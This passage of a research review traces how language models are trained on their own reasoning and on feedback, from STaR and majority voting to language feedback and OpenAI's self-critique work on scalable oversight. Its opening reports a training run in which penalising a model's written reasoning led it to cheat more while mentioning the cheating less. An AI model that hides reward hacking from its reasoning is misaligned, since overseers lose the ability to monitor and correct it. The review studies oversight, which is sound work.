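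*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. This opportunity could disappear if models do more of their work outside the text. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI planned for its Astra model to use recurrent depth, a technique that lets the model operate outside the usual sequence of written steps.

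Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During this small run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned cheating about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not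 penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Constitutional AI did not apply this kind of pressure, because it rewarded neither the critiques nor the reasoning about A and B for looking harmless. The program drops each critique before finetuning, and the second stage passes only the chosen label to preference model training. The critiques and reasoning could still be unfaithful for the other reasons, and Bai and colleagues did not test whether they were.

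## STaR: training a model on its own successful reasoning (March 2022)

Wei and colleagues avoided having to write out reasoning for thousands of questions by prompting the model instead of finetuning it. *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, still finetunes the model, but on written reasoning, or rationales, that the model generates itself. Zelikman and colleagues, at Stanford and Google, needed only a few handwritten examples (ten for CommonsenseQA) and a large set of questions with known answers.

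### The loop

1. The model reads the worked examples and a new question, then writes a rationale and an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known one and keeps the rationale if they match.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes another rationale. This step is rationalization. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, the program keeps it and removes the hint.
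4. The researchers finetune the original pretrained model on everything the program kept.
5. The finetuned model returns to step 1, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions. The model answers 400 correctly, and the program keeps those rationales. The model then retries the other 600 with hints. It writes rationales that reach the right answer for 300 of them, and the program drops the 300 it still gets wrong. The researchers finetune the original model on the 700 remaining rationales.

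The new model then tries all 1,000 questions again. If it solves 550 alone and another 200 with hints, the second training set has 750 new rationales. The researchers set aside the first 700. To avoid overfitting, they finetune the original model on the 750 instead of continuing to train the model from round one, so improvements carry over between rounds only through the training data.

Without rationalization, a question the model can't solve contributes nothing to training, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. Removing the hint from the training example makes it look as if the model found the answer unaided, as it will have to do later. In some experiments, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data, and the model learned to copy them. When asked where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, for example, the model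 wrote that people wait for flights at an airport but answered "train station".

The loop's outline comes from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017. In that method an "apprentice" learns by self-play and by imitating a slower "expert", and the improved apprentice then replaces the expert. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration and compare their answer check to the expert's feedback. Unlike the expert, though, the answer key doesn't improve as the model does. They also don't train a separate value function, a model that estimates how promising a position is, as some related systems do.

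### Why filtering approximates a policy gradient

The quantity that STaR tries to raise is expected correctness, the number of training questions the model can expect to answer correctly. For question xᵢ with known answer yᵢ, let r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ be the rationale and answer that the model samples. The objective is

J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

where E is the average over the model's possible outputs, and 1(…) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Changing the model's parameters changes J only by changing the probability p of each output. Because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J is also an average over sampled outputs:

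∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The first factor is 0 for a wrong answer, which removes the sample from the sum, and 1 for a right answer, which leaves the direction that ordinary finetuning on that rationale and answer would move the model. Discarding the failures and finetuning on the rest therefore approximates a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that samples outputs and makes the rewarded ones more likely.

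STaR only approximates this formula. It takes the model's most likely output for each question instead of averaging over many outputs, which reduces noise but seldom explores unusual rationales. It also takes many training steps on the same batch of data. Rationalization departs further from the formula, since the model is given the answer when it writes those rationales and might rarely have written them otherwise. Zelikman and colleagues suggest treating these rationales as samples from a different distribution, and leave the exact connection to later work.

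### Results with a small model

The experiments used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, well below the size at which Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting began to help. The table gives accuracy on the development set of CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options, so random guessing scores about 20%.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, examples without rationales | 20.9 |
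| GPT-J, examples with rationales | 36.6 |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), examples with rationales | 55.6 |
| GPT-J, finetuned on answers alone | 60.0 |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 (about 30 times larger), finetuned on answers alone | 73.0 |

The last two scores differ by about six questions out of 1,221. However, the comparison is between a small model that reasons first and a large GPT-3 model that answers directly. The researchers also reported STaR's best result from their rounds, which may slightly overstate its performance. They included the worked examples in the finetuning data. When they left these out, STaR did worse, scoring 69.9% with rationalization and only 60.9% without it, barely above GPT-J finetuned on answers alone.

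For arithmetic, the model added numbers of up to five digits using the scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues. It began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. One round with rationalization raised that to 32%, and after 16 rounds overall accuracy was 89.5%. A model trained on 10,000 sums without rationales reached 76.3%. STaR drew 10,000 sums from a pool of 50,000 for every round, so it may have seen a wider variety than that model did. Without rationalization, the model improved in stages. It generally added numbers of a given length poorly until it could add shorter ones well.

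GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, was much harder. STaR solved 10.7% of them, compared with 5.8% for GPT-J finetuned on answers alone and 3.1% for GPT-J with worked examples in its prompt. Rationalization contributed only about 0.5% of the training questions, or some 37 problems, and accuracy without it was 10.1%. It probably helped so little because the final number in a word problem reveals little about the steps that lead to it, whereas the answer to a sum already contains most of the digits the scratchpad needs.

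Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 crowdworkers rank rationales for CommonsenseQA questions. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above those GPT-J wrote from examples alone, and 74% more likely to prefer STaR's to human-written ones. The human rationales came from a crowdsourced collection in which "This word was most relevant" appeared more than 150 times, and the researchers did not take the second result as a sign that STaR could explain answers as well as people can.

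### Right answers from bad reasoning

The first round works only if the starting model does better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic. A different problem arises when guesses are often right. On 1,000 yes/no questions, a model that guessed would get about 500 right, and the program would keep all 500 rationales, however poor. With five options it would keep about 200, and with five-digit sums almost none. Zelikman and colleagues had no way to remove the bad reasoning in such cases and called this an open problem.

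Some bad reasoning also got through on CommonsenseQA. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs home. The model's rationale was that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer is a tree. On GSM8K, solutions with far fewer steps than the human version were usually right by luck, but sometimes they were better. In one problem, a van carries 180 bottles of various drinks, and the driver leaves half of each kind at the first house. The human solution counts each kind separately, but the model divided 180 by 2.

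The researchers also tried to recover failures without hints, by sampling more attempts at each question with more randomness. The model then reached the right answer by wrong reasoning more often, and training on those rationales made it worse. In arithmetic, its scratchpads eventually became meaningless. Selecting rationales by their answers can also strengthen a stereotype if it helps the model predict the expected answer.

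Tests on newer models show uneven gains. *EpiCaR* used three rounds of STaR on six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models and measured accuracy on competition maths. Accuracy rose for four models and fell for two. The largest gain was from 45.9% to 49.5%, on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. The same results give mixed support to the warning that training only on successes makes models overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew sharply for one model, from 0.093 to 0.273, grew slightly for two, and shrank slightly for three.

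### An answer key instead of a critique

Rationalization gives the model a second attempt after a failure, but the model does not revise its first rationale. The prompt for the second attempt contains the question and the correct answer but leaves out the failed rationale, and nobody writes a critique of that rationale. In the notation of Saunders and colleagues, with Y for the known answer and R for a rationale, rationalization is (Q, Y) → R.

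STaR relies entirely on known answers to judge the model's reasoning, which is a form of oracle feedback. It uses this feedback only to build the training data, so the finished model answers new questions without it.

### A majority vote instead of known answers

Seven months later, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed the need for known answers in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They used self-consistency, a technique from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) that samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. *STaR* had already suggested that such a vote could replace known answers.

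In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees and leaves a 20% tip. Two of the model's solutions calculate $90 for the food and $18 for the tip, for a total of $108. A third leaves out the appetizer and gets $96. The program keeps the two that agree and drops the third. In the experiments, the model wrote 32 solutions per question, and the program kept every one that reached the most common answer. The researchers then finetuned the model on the kept solutions, in a mixture of formats with and without worked examples and reasoning.

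Voting raised the GSM8K score of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, and finetuning then raised the score with voting to 82.1%. A single answer from the finetuned model was often about as accurate as a vote among many answers from the original.

If a model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote selects that mistake for training. Huang and colleagues found that on the GSM8K training questions, wrong majority answers usually had fewer votes than correct ones. This is reassuring for a model that already solves more than half the problems, but the pattern would probably not hold for GPT-J, which solved 3%. Huang and colleagues also describe their results as stronger than STaR's, but PaLM is 90 times the size of GPT-J, so the scores don't show which method is better.

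Later work still uses majority voting but has found limits to it. In tests on several Qwen2.5 models, *Better, Faster* (2026) found that training on majority answers worked slightly less well than training on known ones, but still brought an average gain of 6.14%. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on majority votes produce less diverse solutions. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that a program can count votes only when answers match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do. Two sensible replies to a harmful request will rarely have the same wording, so majority voting would not have given Anthropic a way to filter its revisions.

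### From STaR to reasoning models

Companies now commonly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train models for maths and programming. A program checks each answer, and the result becomes the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which proposed the method under that name, calls STaR closely related. The main difference is that STaR collects a dataset before each round of finetuning, while RLVR updates the model continually as it produces answers.

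*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by extending this approach, with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, whereas STaR ignores them. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which is the problem Zelikman and colleagues had tried to solve with hints.

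During training, R1-Zero began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not taught it to. Rewarding a model for its final answer can thus lead it to correct itself within a chain of thought, without anyone asking for a critique.

DeepSeek also used a step much like STaR's when it built the final R1 model. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from a model it had already trained with reinforcement learning, keeping only correct responses. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), it then finetuned the original base model rather than the latest version. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same pattern for a model designed for agents in the physical world. Its developers sample four solutions per question and require a correct answer. They also favour questions on which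 the solutions agree, to reduce lucky guesses.

The requirement that the starting model beat chance now looks incomplete. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches. Llama caught up when the researchers finetuned it on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning. This worked even when every example ended in a wrong answer and STaR would therefore have discarded it.

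Rationalization also has a later descendant, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which uses one model as both student and teacher. The student attempts a problem, then is trained to match the teacher's predictions for each token of that attempt. The teacher has the reference solution in its prompt but generates no text itself. The student therefore gets guidance on every token, even in a failed attempt, whereas STaR treats every token of a successful rationale as equally good. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 37.1% to 42.5% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and from 61.8% to 63.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

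The reference solution probably does not explain these gains. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, found that the solution barely changed the teacher's predictions. The teacher ran in a mode that reasons at length and the student did not, so the student mostly learned to behave like the longer mode. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested this by withholding the solution from the teacher, and the student improved more in four of six comparisons. When both ran in the longer mode, however, a teacher without the solution was identical to the student, so the student could learn nothing from it. Adding the solution in that setup raised accuracy on the training problems by 2.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

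## Advice and feedback written by people: Ethical-Advice Taker (2021) and training with language feedback (2022)

STaR needs questions with known answers, but two other projects used written guidance from people instead. Ethical-Advice Taker (2021) gave models general ethical advice before they answered, and the advice mostly had little effect on their answers. In the other project, a group wrote comments on a model's drafts and trained a model on the improved versions. The results looked promising in 2022, but some did not hold up when the group repeated the work with fifty times as much feedback.

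### Advice about stereotypes

In a 1960 paper, John McCarthy imagined an "advice taker", a machine that would accept statements in a formal language and use them in its decisions. *Ethical-Advice Taker*, from the University of California, Los Angeles and the Allen Institute for AI, tested whether language models could do something similar with plain English. It used reading comprehension, in which a model reads a short paragraph and picks out the words that answer a question.

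In one example, a paragraph describes an atheist man getting off a flight to visit a Buddhist man, and a model is asked who sneaked across the border illegally. The paragraph doesn't contain the answer, so the model has no good reason to prefer either man. Ethical-Advice Taker takes such questions, about religion, ethnicity and gender, from an existing collection called UnQover and adds some new ones. It then puts a sentence of advice before the question, saying, for example, that judging whether someone is a criminal by their religion is discrimination.

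A model could pass this test without understanding the advice if it treated both people equally whenever the input contained any advice. Zhao and colleagues therefore added several controls.

| What the model reads | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Ethical advice | Give both people the same score |
| Adversarial advice, which recommends the stereotype | Choose the person it was already biased towards |
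| Irrelevant advice, such as advice about gender in a question about religion | Keep the scores it gave without advice |
| A paragraph that does contain the answer | Choose the right person, even after ethical advice |

The researchers wrote all 312 pieces of advice themselves. Their main model was RoBERTa-large, which has about 345 million parameters and was already trained to answer ordinary reading questions. Ethical advice did not reduce the model's bias, and the model did not behave as intended in the control conditions either. A question-answering system built on T5, a larger family of models, did no better. Its bigger versions were more biased than the smaller ones, and the advice had no effect on them either.

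The researchers finetuned RoBERTa on questions about religion only. The training brought the two people's scores together after ethical advice, raised the favoured person's score after adversarial advice, and discouraged any change after irrelevant advice. With a few thousand examples, the model learned to follow ethical and adversarial advice about religion, including in questions and wording it had not seen. Some of this carried over to ethnicity, but almost none to gender. The model also struggled to recognise irrelevant advice, and to favour the right person when the paragraph gave the answer. It seems to have learned to answer a particular kind of question about religion more than to take advice.

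In this experiment, the model reads the advice and answers once, and it can only pick words from the paragraph. In Saunders and colleagues' notation, with P for the advice, the task is (Q, P) → A. The model never criticises or rewrites anything, but Bai and colleagues cite the experiment among methods "very similar" to their own first stage.

### Larger models that followed the advice

Two months after Constitutional AI, another Anthropic team got the opposite result. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained with RLHF. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab on Uber, and asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The researchers added a request for an unbiased answer that did not rely on stereotypes. When the largest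 model was given this request and wrote out some reasoning before answering, its bias score fell by 84%. The ability to self-correct appeared at about 22 billion parameters.

Ganguli and colleagues suspected that their result differed from the 2021 one mainly because their models were much larger and had been through RLHF, and possibly because they used different questions. The answer format may also matter, since their multiple-choice questions included the option "Can't be determined", whereas RoBERTa had to find its answer in the paragraph and could stay neutral only by scoring two people equally. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the instructions worked better on the same questions as Anthropic's models grew.

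A model can also respond to advice without following it accurately. In a test about admitting students to a law school course, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3%. When Ganguli and colleagues told it not to rely on race and had it reason first, it favoured Black students by 7%. They note that some people may want such a correction in some settings, but it doesn't match the instruction.

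Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, found this ability in much smaller models. They tested seven models, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes helped every one with at least 3.8 billion parameters. The 3.8-billion-parameter model was Microsoft's Phi-3, which had extensive safety training, while the smaller models came from other families, so the threshold may reflect training as much as size.

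Liu and colleagues also instructed the models to give biased answers. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models became more biased on every test, and the other two models above the threshold became more biased on some. Liu and colleagues count this as a safety failure, but Zhao and colleagues would have counted it as a success, because they used bad advice to check whether a model understood what it read. A model that can follow good advice can usually follow bad advice too, unless it has been trained to tell them apart.

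### Feedback on a draft

General advice can't mention a mistake that the model has yet to make. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, a group based at New York University had people comment on what the model had actually written. (Ethan Perez, the last-named author, was later also an author of Constitutional AI.) The task was to summarise posts from the website Reddit, and the method had four steps:

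1. A model writes a summary, and a person writes feedback on it.
2. The model reads the post, the summary and the feedback, and writes 20 revisions.
3. A program keeps the revision that is most similar to the feedback.
4. The researchers finetune a model to produce the kept revision from the post alone.

The finetuned model needs no feedback when it summarises a new post. Constitutional AI follows the same outline, except that a model writes the critique and there is no step for picking the best of several revisions.

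To measure similarity, the program uses a model that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. If **f** is the embedding of the feedback and **r** that of a revision, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**f** · **r**) / (‖**f**‖ ‖**r**‖)

Choosing a summary because it resembles a comment about a summary makes sense only if the comment describes what a good summary would contain, as the comments in this study often did.

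In one example, a woman suspects that her boyfriend visited an old flame. In the model's first summary, she wonders whether to ask her "committed" boyfriend if he lied about it. The feedback is that the post doesn't emphasise commitment and that the summary should mention three details: the visit came early in the relationship, he denied it when they were both drunk, and he has lied before. The chosen revision drops "committed" and includes all three. When the researchers asked for a revision without giving the feedback, the model kept "committed" and added only that she was torn about what to do.

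### Whether the model can use feedback

Before testing summaries, Scheurer and colleagues ran a simpler test with one correct answer. A program generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, such as "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot." The model had to remove one to three specified words and leave everything else unchanged. The table shows how often its revision matched the target exactly. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The model sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

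| Parameters | GPT-3 (%) | InstructGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 175 billion | 38.5 | 35.6 |

Only the largest models could do this to any useful extent, and even they failed more than 60% of the time, though even one stray change elsewhere in the sentence counted as a failure. Training models to follow instructions made little difference, perhaps because the prompt was a text to complete rather than a direct request.

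The summaries gave better results. The researchers judged that the chosen revisions addressed at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without the feedback. Evaluators preferred the chosen revisions to the first drafts in 67% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. Revisions written without feedback scored about 50%, no better than the drafts, and many were exact copies of them.

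Critiques made little difference to Anthropic's large models, whose revision request already listed what to remove. Feedback may have mattered more for summaries because the request for a better summary mentioned only general qualities such as accuracy and concision, which left the feedback as the only source of specific complaints.

### A hundred pieces of feedback

In the main experiment, the researchers finetuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 100 chosen revisions and tested it on 100 new posts. In 51% of comparisons, an evaluator preferred its summary to the one the Reddit user had written for their own post. A model finetuned on 100 of InstructGPT's first drafts reached 44%, InstructGPT 35%, and GPT-3 without finetuning 19%.

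Much of the improvement over GPT-3 therefore came from imitating InstructGPT's drafts, which requires no feedback. Feedback accounts for the difference between 44% and 51%, and each figure has a standard error of 5 points. When the evaluator compared the two finetuned models directly, the one trained on revisions won 57% of the time, again with a standard error of 5 points. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

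Two of the researchers wrote the feedback, and one judged the final summaries. The team called its findings initial and planned a larger evaluation.

### Five thousand pieces of feedback

The larger study came out in March 2023, three months after Constitutional AI. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired 31 annotators, who wrote feedback on summaries of 5,000 posts, compared pairs of summaries, and wrote an ideal summary of each post. Collecting the data and evaluating the results cost about $40,000. The researchers called the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback, or ILF.

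The word-removal results were almost the same as before, but choosing revisions by similarity no longer worked. The chosen revision beat one picked at random only 48.3% of the time. The researchers think this is because the annotators' comments were much more varied than the researchers' own. For instance, a comment saying that a summary is misleading may not resemble a summary that isn't misleading.

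The researchers replaced the similarity score with yes-or-no questions to InstructGPT, such as whether the new text incorporated the feedback. The new score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", averaged over five wordings. This method beat random choice 56% of the time, while picking the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Length probably helped because 77% of the feedback concerned how well the summary covered the post, and a longer summary can cover more. They still used the questions because length would be a poor guide for most other tasks.

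The next table shows how often evaluators preferred each model's summaries to human ones. Percentages from different years are not directly comparable, because the 2023 annotators wrote much better summaries than the Reddit users.

| Model | 2022, 100 examples | 2023, 100 examples | 2023, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 finetuned on first drafts | 44.0 | 19.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 finetuned on revisions | 51.0 | 19.6 | 31.3 |
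| InstructGPT, no further training | 35.0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

With 100 examples, finetuning on revisions was no better than finetuning on first drafts, and both models did worse than InstructGPT. The 2022 finding that 100 comments were enough to produce near-human summaries therefore did not hold up. With 5,000 examples, finetuning on revisions did better than finetuning on first drafts, but by only 4 percentage points.

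Scheurer and colleagues also confirmed that feedback improves revisions, but by less than before. Evaluators preferred revisions to first drafts 59.4% of the time when the model had no feedback, 63.9% when it had feedback, and 69.1% when the program also chose the best of five revisions. The chosen revisions fixed the most important problem in the feedback 57.4% of the time. Revisions written without feedback did so 30.8% of the time, so the model could evidently find some of the problems by itself.

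Repeating the whole process gave mixed results. A model finetuned on two rounds of 100 examples each slightly outperformed one finetuned on 200 first-round examples in two batches, but did no better than one finetuned on 200 first-round examples at once.

### Why the method keeps only the best revision

The 2023 study also gave the method a mathematical justification. For a post x, suppose the ideal model would produce each summary y with a probability that rises with its quality R:

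p\*(y | x) ∝ exp(β R(y, x))

A larger β concentrates the probability on the best summaries. To bring a model π close to this ideal, training would minimise

L = −Σ p\*(y | x) log π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible summaries. Nobody can sample from p\* directly. The researchers instead sample from q, the distribution of revisions that results when a model writes a draft, a person comments, and a model revises. To correct for the substitution, they weight each revision by p\*/q.

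They can't calculate q either, so they assume it is about the same for every sampled revision. They also estimate R by asking whether the revision incorporates the feedback. If β is very large, almost all the weight then falls on the revision with the highest score, y\*, and the loss becomes

L ≈ −log π(y\* | x)

This is ordinary finetuning on one revision per post. STaR's version of the calculation includes every correct sample and no wrong ones, whereas this one includes only the top-scoring revision, even if it is poor. The argument therefore relies on good feedback and a reliable score, and similarity was not a reliable score.

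### What the feedback costs

Writing feedback on a short summary took annotators about three times as long as choosing between two summaries, and almost as long as writing an ideal one. They spent about 62 seconds on a comparison, 183 seconds on feedback, and 196 seconds on an ideal summary.

In a separate evaluation with 5,000 training examples, the researchers compared ways of using this work:

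| Method | Preferred to human summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| Finetuning on feedback followed by revisions | 26.1 |
| Finetuning on ideal summaries | 35.4 |
| Finetuning on revisions | 36.0 |
| InstructGPT, best of 64 according to a preference model | 45.1 |
| Finetuning on revisions, then best of 64 | 50.8 |

Finetuning on revisions worked about as well as finetuning on human-written summaries. It scored 31.3% to 28.9% in the main evaluation, a small difference given the standard errors of 1.7 points. The scores were this close even though people clearly preferred the human summaries to the revisions. The researchers suggest that text written by one model is easier for another to imitate.

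The preference model did better than either and used only the quicker comparisons, but the system had to write 64 summaries for every one it kept. Combining the preference model with finetuning on revisions worked best, so the two kinds of feedback seem to teach partly different things. A model trained to write feedback on a draft before revising it scored lowest, though the researchers thought better tuning might help.

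*Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a post about this work, acknowledges that the researchers had not shown that the method needs less data than the alternatives. It also notes that a preference model can keep scoring new answers after people stop giving feedback, whereas this method needs a new comment for every draft, which people must write unless a model learns to do it.

### Feedback on computer programs

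The evidence is stronger for programming, where tests can check a revision. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, used a model with 6.1 billion parameters and a set of basic Python problems. In one example, the model's program should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them. A person explains the mistake and suggests stepping through the list two at a time. A second copy of the model, finetuned to make such repairs, then rewrites the program. The researchers keep the new version only if it passes the tests.

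The original model solved 26% of the test problems at the first attempt. Finetuning on the correct solutions supplied with the problems lowered this to 22%, while finetuning on the repaired programs raised it to 36%. The test set had only 100 problems, but this gain is much larger than any that feedback produced on summaries. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method makes better use of data than training only on correct examples. The filter probably explains part of the gain, since it removes failed revisions more reliably than similarity or InstructGPT's judgments could for summaries.

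The researchers also tried having InstructGPT write the comments. According to *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, it often merely restated the task or praised programs that didn't work, yet its revisions were often correct. People's comments identified more of the bugs and were always relevant.

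## OpenAI's self-critiquing models (June 2022)

The people who wrote feedback for Scheurer and colleagues had to find the faults in each summary themselves. Six weeks after that project's first paper, OpenAI presented models that wrote this kind of feedback. Saunders and colleagues intended the models to help human judges, as a step towards scalable oversight. Without such help, a model trained on people's ratings might learn to give answers that look good but contain errors the raters keep missing.

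Three proposals from 2018 had already suggested that AI systems could help with the judging. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two agents argue in short turns and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents that people have already trained help give feedback to the next agent on a harder task (explained in the survey *AI Alignment*, 2023).

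All of this depends on the help being easier to check than the original answer. Confirming a reported bug, for example, usually takes less work than finding one. Saunders and colleagues express the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. Let V(Q, A, C) mean that a person shown critique C of answer A to question Q would accept it as valid. A good answer is then one that satisfies

∃A ∀C: not V(Q, A, C)

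In words, there is an answer with no valid objection. The models search for answers and objections, and the person only has to check V. In theory, this lets people supervise harder problems than they could by rating answers unaided, but only if the models find an objection whenever one exists.

### Six tasks for one model

The main task was to summarise what a text says about a given topic. In the paper's example, the text is a story about a quiet king who does jobs himself instead of giving orders, and it ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The task is to summarise the story's setting.

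| Task | Notation | Minecraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Q → A | The story takes place in a medieval kingdom |
| Judge whether the answer has a flaw | (Q, A) → yes or no | Yes |
| Critique | (Q, A) → C | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game |
| Judge whether the critique is helpful | (Q, A, C) → yes or no | Yes |
| Revision with a critique | (Q, A, C) → A′ | The kingdom is now "in the video game Minecraft" |
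| Direct revision | (Q, A) → A′ | None given |

The models learned these tasks by imitating people. For the training set, OpenAI's contractors supplied 15,277 critiques of summaries, 14,323 revisions and 41,724 judgements of whether a critique was helpful. They also wrote more than 19,000 critiques for other question-answering and summarising tasks. Each critique had to make one specific point, so "This answer could be better" was not acceptable. The researchers removed the critique from half of the revision examples to create examples of direct revision.

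Contractors worked in rounds, first writing questions and summaries, then criticising summaries from a model trained on that data, and finally judging critiques from a model trained on their earlier critiques. Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all six tasks together, so that it would also be able to criticise any mistake it could recognise when answering. For the two yes-or-no tasks, they used the probability of "yes" as a score to rank answers by how likely they were to be flawed and critiques by how likely they were to help.

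Anthropic's loop needed no human critiques beyond a few examples in the prompt, and OpenAI's results gave some reason to think this could work. InstructGPT wrote surprisingly helpful critiques when given only instructions or a few examples, even though it had not been trained for this. The model OpenAI trained to write critiques was helpful more often, but human critiques were still clearly better.

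### Whether the critiques helped people find flaws

In the main experiment, contractors listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Half the contractors worked alone. The other half saw eight critiques from the model, with duplicates removed, and could click to adopt a critique and then edit it. A different person worked on each of the six resulting conditions.

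Contractors with assistance found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of misleading summaries that their authors judged valid | 73% | 71% |
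| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The total number of flaws is weak evidence by itself. People edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they might have been accepting false ones. The planted flaws are a better test because the person who wrote the misleading summary knew what was wrong with it. That person also judged the other critiques, and the share that were valid barely fell. (The paper's summary of its contributions describes the improvement on planted flaws as 50%, but an increase from 27% to 45% is two-thirds.)

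The researchers had first tried to show that critiques help people choose the better of two answers, the judgement RLHF uses. Critiques written by people helped significantly, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been chance, and the team dropped the experiment. The paper therefore shows that the model helped people list flaws, but not that it would improve the data for RLHF.

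Summarising was also too easy a task to show much benefit. People needed only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and the people who wrote critiques to train the model came from the same pool as the people it was helping. A former colleague of the team shared OpenAI's paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and called it "a promising sign of life" but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach works in practice.

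Five months later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, used tasks with more room for improvement. Specialists could answer the questions, but neither ordinary participants nor the model could answer them well alone. Participants who chatted with the unreliable model did substantially better than the model and better than they had done without it. The model was a general assistant, so the study supports AI help for human judges but didn't test critiques in particular.

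### Larger models and their own mistakes

A larger model may write better critiques, but its answers also contain fewer obvious mistakes to criticise. When Saunders and colleagues compared five models, people found no flaws in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, compared with more than 30% of the strongest model's. The larger models' critiques of their own summaries were still helpful more often, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw. The pattern was less consistent on simpler artificial tasks, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think it was a general law.

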